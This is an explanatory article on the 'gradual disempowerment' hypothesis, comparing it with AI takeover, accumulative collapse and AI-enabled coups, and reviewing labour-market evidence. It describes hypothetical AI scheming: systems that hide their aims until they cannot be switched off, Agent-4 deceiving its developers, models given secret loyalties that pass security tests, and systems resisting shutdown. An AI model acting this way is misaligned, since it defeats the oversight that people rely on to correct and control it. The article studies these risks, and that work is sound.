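# Gradual disempowerment: how people could lose influence over their institutions to AI without a takeover, and what might prevent it

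## What is gradual disempowerment?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could permanently lose influence over their economies, states and cultures as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces them in the roles that make those institutions depend on people. Unlike an AI takeover, it doesn't require any AI system to seize power. The loss would build up from many small replacements, each reasonable to whoever makes it. Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues named the hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025 and published a shorter version of the paper, *Position*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

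Suppose a town of twenty thousand people adopts AI a bit at a time. A furniture shop starts using an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) to order stock, and when its buyer retires, the owner doesn't hire a replacement. An accounting firm stops taking on trainees. The insurance office, the town's largest employer, halves its claims staff, then halves it again after a rival in the next county cuts prices. The council has an AI system answer planning letters, which takes it a minute, and later has it draft the budget too, because its drafts are better than the treasurer's. Nobody means any harm. Prices fall, letters get answered, and a payment from the national government covers most of the lost wages.

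Then the council proposes to cut the early bus. Ten years before, the insurance office would have fought the cut because half its clerks came in on that bus, and the council would have listened because its revenue came, directly or indirectly, from the clerks' wages. Now the office has no clerks. The residents can still write letters and vote, and they may even save the bus. But the office no longer needs them to be on time, healthy and trained, and the council no longer depends on their earnings, so neither has the same reason to push for things the residents want without being asked.

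### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues set out the argument as six claims. By a societal system they mean a large arrangement, such as an economy, a state or a culture, that people act within and that shapes their future. In plain words, the claims run:

1. Today's societal systems mostly deliver what people want, though nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems need human work and thought in order to run.
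3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both of these weaken, and what the systems produce might drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people. AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do, which would widen the drift.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can worsen the others. A rich industry, for instance, can buy influence over the laws that govern it.
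6. If the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people would probably end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes. In the extreme they could not keep themselves alive, and that would be an existential catastrophe.

The last claim is the conclusion and the others are its premises. The argument depends most on the premise that institutions drift once they need people less, which the authors qualify with "might". *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, states the same premise without the hedge: systems that rely less on people will serve them less well. With "might" in the premise, the argument establishes a danger but not how likely it is.

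The list also omits a necessary premise, that institutions will come to rely on people less. Kulveit and colleagues argue for this separately, saying that competition will push institutions in this direction because a firm or state that keeps people in charge of every decision loses ground to one that doesn't. The loss of influence also has to last. People have lost control of institutions many times and later recovered it. Kulveit and colleagues expect a different result with AI because those earlier institutions still depended on people. Rulers needed people to do the work, which left the ruled with some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. An automated state or economy might have no such limit.

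### Explicit control and implicit alignment

Explicit control is deliberate steering of a societal system. Workers use it when they strike to change what their employer does.

Implicit alignment is the tendency of a system to serve people because it needs their labour, thought or consent, whether or not anyone is trying to make it serve them. The paper gives the example of coffee. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because farmers, hauliers and baristas, most of them looking after their own interests, keep up a long supply chain. They supply this customer because the customer can pay, mainly with money earned by doing work that somebody else wants done. If that work loses its value and no other income replaces the wage, they no longer have a reason to supply the customer. The insurance office that would once have defended the early bus is a smaller example.

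Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit alignment matters more than explicit control, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. Much explicit control also depends on it. For example, a strike hurts an employer only as long as the employer needs the strikers. A vote, however, counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, so elections look like the form of explicit control most likely to survive automation. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that elections would be enough, because a state that relies on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

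### What the authors mean by alignment

In most writing on AI safety, alignment means roughly whether an AI system does what its developers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to institutions. They use it for the degree to which any system, whether a chatbot or a national economy, gives humans what they want, individually or collectively.

"Gradual Disempowerment" claims that some mechanisms keep institutions partly in line with what people want, and that AI threatens those mechanisms. It does not claim that today's institutions are just. A footnote sets that question aside, and the paper points out that markets have supported many exchanges that people now find repugnant and that human demand still sustains a trafficking industry. 80,000 Hours defends the claim that institutions are partly in line with what people want by noting that, over the long run, humanity has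 grown more numerous, richer and longer-lived despite wars and pollution.

This is a modest starting point that even a critic of existing institutions can accept, but the definition is loose. "What humans want" does not specify whose wants count when people disagree, so an institution that serves a small group very well could still be hard to score. People's wants also change with their culture. The paper acknowledges this and responds that one can still study how cultural patterns affect human welfare. That is true, but welfare differs from preference, since people can want what harms them. The difference matters little when the question is whether a household can afford food, but it matters a good deal when AI-made entertainment has changed what the household enjoys.

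### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. The town with its low prices and government payment is an example. As a cultural comparison, Kulveit and colleagues point to many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and a wider reach than before, while their cultures remain marginal within the surrounding states.

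Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. For example, AI-run businesses might outbid households for land and energy until most people could not afford necessities, even while the economy grew fast by every usual measure.

Whether relative disempowerment would be a catastrophe is debatable. Kulveit and colleagues think it would be an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living fell, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its own choosing. 80,000 Hours concedes that some versions might look like a utopia, with people happy in a society that benevolent AI systems manage, and that humanity might one day willingly give way to AI successors it thought worthy. It worries about an unintentional handover that few people would endorse. Its practical argument seems stronger. People who have lost some of their influence are less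 able to prevent further losses, so the comfortable condition may not be stable. If so, even someone who cares only about absolute disempowerment has reason to watch for the relative kind.

### Can AI replace people, and would anyone let it?

Past machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into the work that remained. A calculator, for example, still needed someone who knew which sum to do. The hypothesis requires AI that can also take over the remaining work, across most of what people do for institutions.

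Companies already offer AI agents that act on people's behalf. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for customers on its more expensive plans, and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December (Fortune, December 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with the company's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, October 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). AI has also moved into roles that only people used to fill, including tutor, friend, lover and therapist (Pillay, 2026, TIME).

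Evidence from workplaces is narrower. In April 2026, a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported on more than 20 companies. Its main result, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*, was that where the companies used AI, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time running processes by hand. The working group found no consistent change in the skills the jobs required. These workers' tasks have changed, but their firms still need them. The study doesn't show whether supervision will remain a human job or is a stage before firms need no workers at all.

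People might allow gradual disempowerment because each step benefits whoever takes it, as in a scenario described by 80,000 Hours. A financial firm's AI outtrades its human rivals, and a politician with AI advisers wins an election. These early adopters gain power, so their competitors copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price drops, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials who want to change a public service find that they don't understand the systems running it well enough. Only then do people start to see that the AI systems have been pursuing measures of success that don't quite match what is good for people. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, made the same case about investment in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He said investors will ask why they should fund human workers who are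 less competitive and return less than a fully automated alternative.

### Where the idea came from

The worry predates the term "gradual disempowerment". Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He sorted these risks by how they end, including "bangs", which are sudden disasters, and "whimpers", in which an advanced successor to human civilisation arises and then evolves, gradually but irrevocably, until the things people value have all but disappeared. Bostrom thought a whimper might take a long time, but that near-term choices could decide whether it happened, and that the only feasible way to avoid it might be to prevent it from starting. Under his definition, Kulveit and colleagues can treat a loss of influence as existential even if nobody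 dies, because a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential is enough.

*Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post by Scott Alexander on the blog Slate Star Codex, illustrates the idea with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first, the inventor wants to improve the world, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program, and each change is good for profits. Next, an automated investment fund comes to own the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other companies like it. This economy is flourishing by the usual statistics, even though it no longer involves or serves any people.

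Alexander then argued against himself. Companies are founded to sell to people, or to companies that do, and people provide the initial funding, so a closed loop, such as a steel mine and a maker of mining robots that trade only with each other, would have to form by accident. He also didn't expect this future because he thought a superintelligent AI would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. His point about demand is an objection to an economy with no human customers, but a weaker objection to one in which people remain customers while their share of total spending shrinks.

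In *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* (2018), the economists Korinek and Stiglitz contrasted the view that AI is one more wave of automation with the view that it will replace humans in thinking, their last advantage over machines. "We are clearly not there yet", they wrote, but human labour would be redundant once AI could match people in general. In a book chapter of the same year, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, they speculated about a "Malthusian destiny", which Kulveit and colleagues explain as AI multiplying so fast and competing so hard for resources that people can no longer afford necessities and may be too weak to defend their property. Korinek and Stiglitz also argued that, under plausible conditions, taxes could compensate the people who would otherwise lose from new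 technology.

Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch and Atoosa Kasirzadeh each described slow-building AI catastrophes between 2019 and 2024. Earlier work had mostly considered the economy or culture in isolation. In their 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues argued that economies, cultures and states could all come to depend less on people at the same time, with each shift making the others worse.

Specialist outlets such as The Decoder covered the paper, and on 19 October 2026 CBS News introduced the term to a wide audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* (2026). A day later, EconoTimes noted that the paper describes a scenario without giving a probability or timetable. In an August 2025 interview, as summarised by Wiblin, Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. He meant the destruction of much of what humanity values, a definition that also covers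 other disasters. 80,000 Hours thinks the problem deserves more work, but says only that it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios is.

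## How does it differ from an AI takeover?

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control against human wishes by acting to seize or secure it. Gradual disempowerment can happen without AI systems seeking control, and this distinguishes the two better than speed does. Writers often describe takeover as the faster one, but some takeover scenarios last for years, and some kinds of automation could be complete within two years.

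### How a takeover would happen

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the takeover story its standard form. Its key idea is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let whoever holds it dominate the world. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build an AI system that can improve its own design. Once it is better at AI research than they are, its abilities grow very fast. It behaves well and prepares in secret while people can still switch it off, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it.

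An AI system could try to take over without hating anyone. Bostrom argued that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that most goals give it reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. For example, a system built to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop people turning it off, because it couldn't make any more paperclips.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more cautious argument in 2021, which needs neither a single dominant system nor a sudden jump in ability. It has six premises about the years up to 2070, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold:

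1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform people at tasks that bring power (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would seek it but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
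5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. This is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%. The argument requires power-seeking, which here means that an AI system acts to gain more control or resources than the people it works for want it to have.

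*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. Its model Agent-4 outperforms the human researchers but has picked up the wrong goals in training, and staff find evidence that it has been deceiving them. In one of the two endings, the company keeps using it because a Chinese rival is only months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 is so useful that officials give it more and more authority and let robot factories spread. In 2030 the AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the company slows down and builds AI it can control, which leaves a small group of executives and officials with enormous power.

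Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are the most certain of these writers. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers train AI systems rather than writing their goals directly, so a superintelligent system would end up with goals only loosely related to those its makers intended. In their view, it would have uses for the matter and energy that people live on, and people would lose the resulting fight. They don't claim to know how, but they compare people to a novice playing a chess program, who can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. They call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

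These writers disagree about how likely a takeover is and how long it would take, but in all four accounts people lose control because AI systems are working to gain it.

### Slower accounts

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two AI failures that he expected to interact. He doubted the stereotypical failure, in which a malicious AI system takes its makers by surprise.

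The first half of the post is about goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error can find a way to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't help Bob work out whether he should. Machine learning would widen the gap between measurable goals and other goals, so AI would most effectively pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want. Automated law enforcement might make the public feel safer, eventually by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Investors might own ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money affects the world. People would repair each stand-in as it failed, until the repairs became too complicated for humans to reason about. There might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

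The second half of Christiano's account is about AI systems that seek influence. Training might produce them by accident, because scoring well in training helps a system gain influence. Testing for niceness could add to the problem if it teaches such a system to seem nice. These systems would make themselves useful for as long as that helped them gain influence. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might then leave society unable to recover if many automated systems failed together, and at that point the influence-seeking systems would stop cooperating. Christiano also imagined a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order and find it ignored.

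Only the first half resembles gradual disempowerment. The second is a takeover, made possible by years of peaceful automation. Even in the first half, the AI systems are misaligned, since they pursue something other than what people want from them, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think institutions could drift while each AI system does the task it was given. One commenter objected that the post's wording led readers to picture a world without robot armies, when by that stage any effective army would be robotic and people who objected would face force they could not overcome. The same is true of gradual disempowerment in a state that has automated its police and soldiers, where there may be no violence only because resistance is hopeless.

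*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. In one of its six types, no group is accountable. Its real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage.

In a fictional example called the "production web", companies adopt software that advises managers, and the managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Firms that keep employing people can't compete on price and go out of business. Automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing then trade more and more with one another, until together they need nothing from anyone else. Their goals are an unclear mix of profit, size and status, which the software learned by imitating business leaders.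 Auditors can't follow the records, and board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are doing harm, people depend on them for basic needs. The companies go on to deplete farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Scott Alexander had doubted that such a closed loop would form except by accident. In Critch and Russell's scenario, it forms because fast companies prefer to deal with other fast companies, since human negotiators slow deals down. That makes the loop more plausible, though it doesn't show that the loop could do without human customers. The scenario's ending also blurs the line with takeover. When people finally try to shut the companies down, the attempt could lead to military conflict, and a company that fights to keep running is seeking power whether or not anyone designed it to.

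*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, typically caused by one superintelligent system, that kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms from many AI systems weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked media have made public debate almost impossible, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars that governments are too weak and distrustful to stop.

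One objection is that humanity has recovered from the collapse of past civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel fast, but most societies recovered from it, so it gives little reason to think that they can't recover from such shocks.

This scenario is slow, but it is not quite gradual disempowerment because it ends with institutions breaking down. Gradual disempowerment can end with institutions that work very well and no longer need people, which may be harder to notice.

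### A coup by people using AI

All of these accounts leave out the simplest way to lose control, which is for other people to take it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examined this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group, or even one person, illegitimately seizes state power by using AI in place of the human support that coups have always needed.

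A general who wants to overthrow a government today has to persuade officers to join and soldiers to obey, and many plots fail at that step. Davidson and colleagues describe several ways AI could remove the need for this cooperation. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leader. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later buys, so that they pass every security test and then switch sides. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use its skill at strategy, hacking and weapons design to outmatch everyone else.

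In a coup carried out with AI, the AI systems may be perfectly aligned with the plotters, so making AI more obedient doesn't help and could make things worse. Proposed remedies include auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, setting rules on how governments may use AI, and giving several parties access to the most capable systems.

### The accounts compared

The table counts the second half of Christiano's post as a takeover and groups the first half, the "whimper", with the production web.

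| | AI takeover | Whimper and production web | Accumulative collapse | Gradual disempowerment | Coup by people using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What drives the loss** | AI systems seek power | Competition, and AI pursuing crude stand-ins for human goals | Many smaller harms, then a shock | Competition to replace people with AI | A small group's ambition |
| **Does any AI intend it?** | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | No | No, though AI may carry out the plotters' plan |
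| **Speed** | Anything from days to decades | Years or decades | Years of decline, then sudden collapse | Probably years or decades, possibly less | A quick seizure, perhaps after long preparation |
| **How misaligned must the AI be?** | Seriously | Moderately | It varies, since misuse can be enough | Disputed, perhaps not at all | Not at all, from the plotters' point of view |
| **Who holds power at the end?** | AI systems | Automated companies and agencies | Possibly nobody | Institutions run by AI, perhaps with a few human owners | The plotters |
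| **What warning is there?** | Perhaps little, since the AI hides its aims | Many signs, but no agreement on what they mean | Repeated smaller crises | Less need for human work, which prosperity may mask | AI replacing soldiers and officials; secret loyalties are hard to spot |
| **Which remedies apply?** | Alignment, tests for deception, containment, a halt | Regulation, and norms for how AI systems interact | Monitoring across many sectors | Measuring and protecting human influence | Audits for hidden loyalties, shared access, limits on government use |

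Distinguishing the types matters in practice because they call for different responses, as the bottom row shows. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she prefers a network of monitors, like the regulators who watch for trouble building up across the financial system. Kulveit and colleagues aim to keep people relevant to institutions that could run without them, which neither central control nor monitoring would achieve by itself. For example, even if a government caught every deceptive AI system in the country, its tax revenue could still stop depending on its citizens.

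### Why speed doesn't separate them

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists "sudden" and "gradual" loss of control as separate risks. These labels can mislead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) treats even the failure of controls on AI models as most likely to emerge gradually. If so, a slow loss of control might be either of Chin's two risks.

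Suppose that the AI systems running several large investment funds secretly want control and spend thirty years pursuing it by legal means. They buy shares, pay for political campaigns and make officials dependent on their excellent advice. These systems are scheming, which means pretending to share people's aims while working towards their own. Christiano allowed for "bloodless revolutions" of this sort, which are still takeovers despite being slow and lawful. One test is to imagine the same funds run by equally skilled systems with no interest in power. If people would then have kept their influence, the scheming caused the loss. If they would have lost it anyway, because funds that kept human managers went out of business, the loss was gradual disempowerment, even though schemers were involved. People living through those thirty years might not be able to tell which was happening.

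Suppose cheap, obedient AI and robots arrive together, and within two years nearly every company and ministry has replaced its staff, though no person or AI system plotted to bring this about. Apart from its speed, this is gradual disempowerment, because the loss of influence comes from thousands of separate decisions to replace people. The speed still matters, since many countries would hold at most one national election in that time. It also changes which danger is more likely. Christiano wrote that with fast enough progress, his expectations start to look more like the stereotype of a sudden AI takeover, because AI would have less time to spread through society before something went wrong inside a laboratory.

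The distinction is hardest to draw when a society comes to depend on AI slowly and then loses control quickly. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. People then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers are together strong enough to stop anyone from reversing the change. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the result of such long-term changes a "state of vulnerability". *AI 2027* follows the same pattern, with officials gladly giving the AI system Agent-5 most of its power.

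It makes sense to call the seizure a takeover and the dependence its cause. The same dependence would help human plotters, who can't do without soldiers until the army is automated. So work against gradual disempowerment can also reduce the risk of a takeover by AI or by people, because a country that can still run its power stations and command its army without AI is harder to take over. Work against takeovers does less to prevent gradual disempowerment, because a test that catches scheming AI systems doesn't reduce a ministry's dependence on the systems that pass it.

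### What official definitions cover

Governments and research bodies usually discuss these dangers as "loss of control". The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the term for AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". That definition might seem to cover gradual disempowerment, since a society that could remove its AI only by wrecking its economy would face an extreme cost.

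Bengio and colleagues exclude gradual disempowerment from their chapter in a footnote. They cover only "active" loss of control, not the "passive" kind, in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that they undermine their own control. They look for AI systems that are able to undermine control, are inclined to do so, and work somewhere that gives them the chance, so a system that is merely better and cheaper than a claims clerk would not qualify.

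They refer readers interested in passive loss to a chapter on human autonomy, which mostly concerns individuals, such as doctors who detect fewer tumours unaided after months of AI help and users who grow attached to chatbots. That chapter mentions that such effects might add up across economic and political systems, but calls the possibility "highly speculative" and notes that nobody has good methods to measure it. They left out passive loss even though the writing group included people who knew the argument: Douglas and Duvenaud, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, as well as Kasirzadeh, Davidson and Hadshar.

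Even without the footnote, the definition would miss important cases, such as an AI system that does exactly what its company asks, or one that helps a president stage a coup. In both cases somebody controls the AI, so the definition doesn't apply, but most people have lost influence over the institution that uses it.

Other definitions differ on this point. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A company might still be able to shut down its model in a country whose hospitals and tax offices could not function without it. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) likewise focuses on human oversight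 that fails to constrain an autonomous AI system.

The broadest official-sounding definition of loss of control comes from *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It includes "passively ceding control", and cites Kulveit and colleagues on how AI systems might slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Bengio, who chaired the Safety Report, was on the agenda's steering committee, so rivalry between the two groups doesn't explain the Safety Report's narrower definition. But most of the agenda's discussion of loss of control is about what AI systems might do to escape or resist oversight. One short paragraph covers the gradual route, and recommends studying it and discussing how people can keep meaningful control of institutions.

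AI companies' own tests have a similar focus. According to Chin, the leading developers typically assess the capabilities needed for sudden loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These tests examine a model before or during its use, so they would not measure how many clerks an insurance office still needs, which is not a property of the model.

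## Would an economy that no longer needs workers still serve people?

The clerks at an insurance office matter even to neighbours who never file a claim, because the clerks spend their wages in the town. If enough of them want rye bread, the baker makes it, and a miller somewhere grinds more rye without needing to be persuaded. But the clerks' tastes affect what gets made only as far as they have money to spend, and most households get their money mainly from work.

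Kulveit and colleagues use two figures to show how much of the American economy works this way. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. The labour share, the fraction of national income paid for work, has stayed near 60% for more than a century. The first figure comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and the second from a dataset kept by the University of Groningen and the University of California, Davis.

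Some consumer spending comes from pensions, dividends and government payments, so it would not fall one for one with wages. Retired people already spend without working. If the share of income paid to workers fell towards zero, what people could buy would depend on who received the rest.

### When would wages collapse?

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy on its way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can. It divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by difficulty, measured as the computing power a machine would need for each one. As technology improves, a frontier moves up this ranking. People can do every task, but machines can do only those the frontier has passed. Output requires all the tasks, so a shortage of any one limits how much the economy can produce.

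At first, automation raises wages. Machines get through the easy tasks in large quantities, which makes the remaining tasks the bottleneck, and firms pay well for the people who can do them. As the frontier advances, the same number of people crowd into fewer tasks and wages start to fall. Let K be the amount of capital (machines of every kind) and L the amount of labour, counted so that a unit of either does the same amount of work. Labour stops being scarce when the automated share of tasks reaches

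K / (K + L)

Beyond that point, some people have to compete with machines for work, and a worker earns only what it would cost to have a machine do the same job.

In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has equal amounts of capital and labour. Wages peak at 46% above their starting level when machines can do 29% of tasks, and return to that level when machines can do half. By then, total output has doubled. Labour's share of income falls throughout, from 100% to about 85% when wages peak and 50% when machines can do half of tasks, so it would give an earlier warning than wages. In a second example, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and soon afterwards drop by about 85%.

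Those examples hold the stock of capital fixed. Korinek and Suh also simulated four economies in which people save and build more machines. Each economy starts with a labour share of 66%.

| Scenario | How automation spreads | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| **Business as usual** | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without ever finishing | They keep rising |
| **Baseline AGI** | Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
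| **Aggressive AGI** | Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| **Bout of automation** | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the settings Korinek and Suh chose, the collapse leaves wages nearly two-thirds below where they started, while output goes on to grow by 18% a year.

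In the two AGI scenarios, wages collapse because Korinek and Suh assume that human tasks have a maximum difficulty, on the grounds that the human brain has finite computing power. Automation eventually passes that maximum, and wages collapse however much people save. If there are always enough harder tasks left, wages can rise forever, provided that people build new machines fast enough to keep up with automation. On the same settings, machines must take over no more than about 18% of the remaining tasks each year. The bout of automation exceeds that limit for a while, so wages fall even though people never run out of tasks.

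Many economists expect AI to create new jobs, as past technologies did. Korinek and Suh reply that a new job is usually a new mixture of old tasks, so a machine that can do each task can do the new job too. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, combines drafting, reading and judging, all of which people did long before. The argument seems right for work where customers care only about the result, but it is weaker where they care who does the work, as they might with priests and judges. In Korinek and Suh's model, enough jobs of that kind can keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

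Scarce natural resources worsen the outlook for wages. When Korinek and Suh add to their model a fixed resource, such as minerals, whose owners receive a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even in their business-as-usual scenario.

### Why firms would adopt AI

For AI to replace workers, firms must also want to use it. Competition is one reason they might, since firms that keep people in charge of every decision may fall behind their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI is easier to scale. A claims assessor takes years to train, but a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night.

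Regulation also encourages employers to choose AI over workers. An employer has to respect minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions for a clerk, but has almost no comparable obligations for software. An insurer that wrongly rejects a claim can face a lawsuit whether a clerk or a program made the decision, so Kulveit and colleagues go too far when they describe AI as operating in a "regulatory vacuum". Still, regulation adds more to the cost of a clerk than to the cost of software, and a government could narrow that difference.

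The fourth pressure comes from expectations. If people think AI will soon do most bookkeeping, students have less reason to study the subject and accounting firms have less reason to take trainees. Some years later there are fewer good bookkeepers, and the firms need the AI. This could happen even if the AI turned out to be worse than expected.

### Has it started?

If firms are investing less in people, an early sign should be that they hire fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, and ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to AI.

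They found no general loss of jobs. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by 10% in the rest. That leaves their employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. The decline came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from letting more of them go. It was largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew where people use it mainly to help with their own work.

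Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it began to open before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. It has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against the common explanation that rising rates caused it.

France shows a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, a post for the Banque de France, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) puts the fall in junior hiring for office jobs at 28%, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts ended too, and total employment at firms that use AI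 heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 companies in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that companies expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

The Canadian evidence is less worrying. A Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Some of the results reflect trends that began before AI was widely available, and Mehdi and Frenette could not tell whether more recent trends came from AI or other causes, such as the aftermath of the pandemic or trade tensions with the United States. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed workers had more trouble getting jobs in exposed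 occupations, but it measured the change from 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

New graduates in the United States were not obviously worse off either. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national household survey and found that new graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 had not risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees.

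The best-supported change is that firms are hiring fewer beginners in some jobs exposed to AI, though it is still unclear how much of this is due to AI. Steady employment doesn't rule out Korinek and Suh's worse scenarios, because wages also hold up at first in their baseline AGI scenario. A sustained fall in the labour share of income would be better evidence of which path an economy was on than the hiring and headcount figures in these studies.

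### When an agent does the shopping

People who still have money can also lose influence over production if they stop choosing what to buy. Online shops have recommended products for years, but customers still decided whether to buy them. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots can already buy things for their users.

Someone who tells an AI agent to find a cheap, reliable washing machine has made the important decision and may save time. But manufacturers now have to get the agent to choose their product. They might improve the machine, or they might only learn which product descriptions the agent is more likely to select. If the agent's developer earns a commission on some brands, the household could end up paying for a machine it would not have chosen itself.

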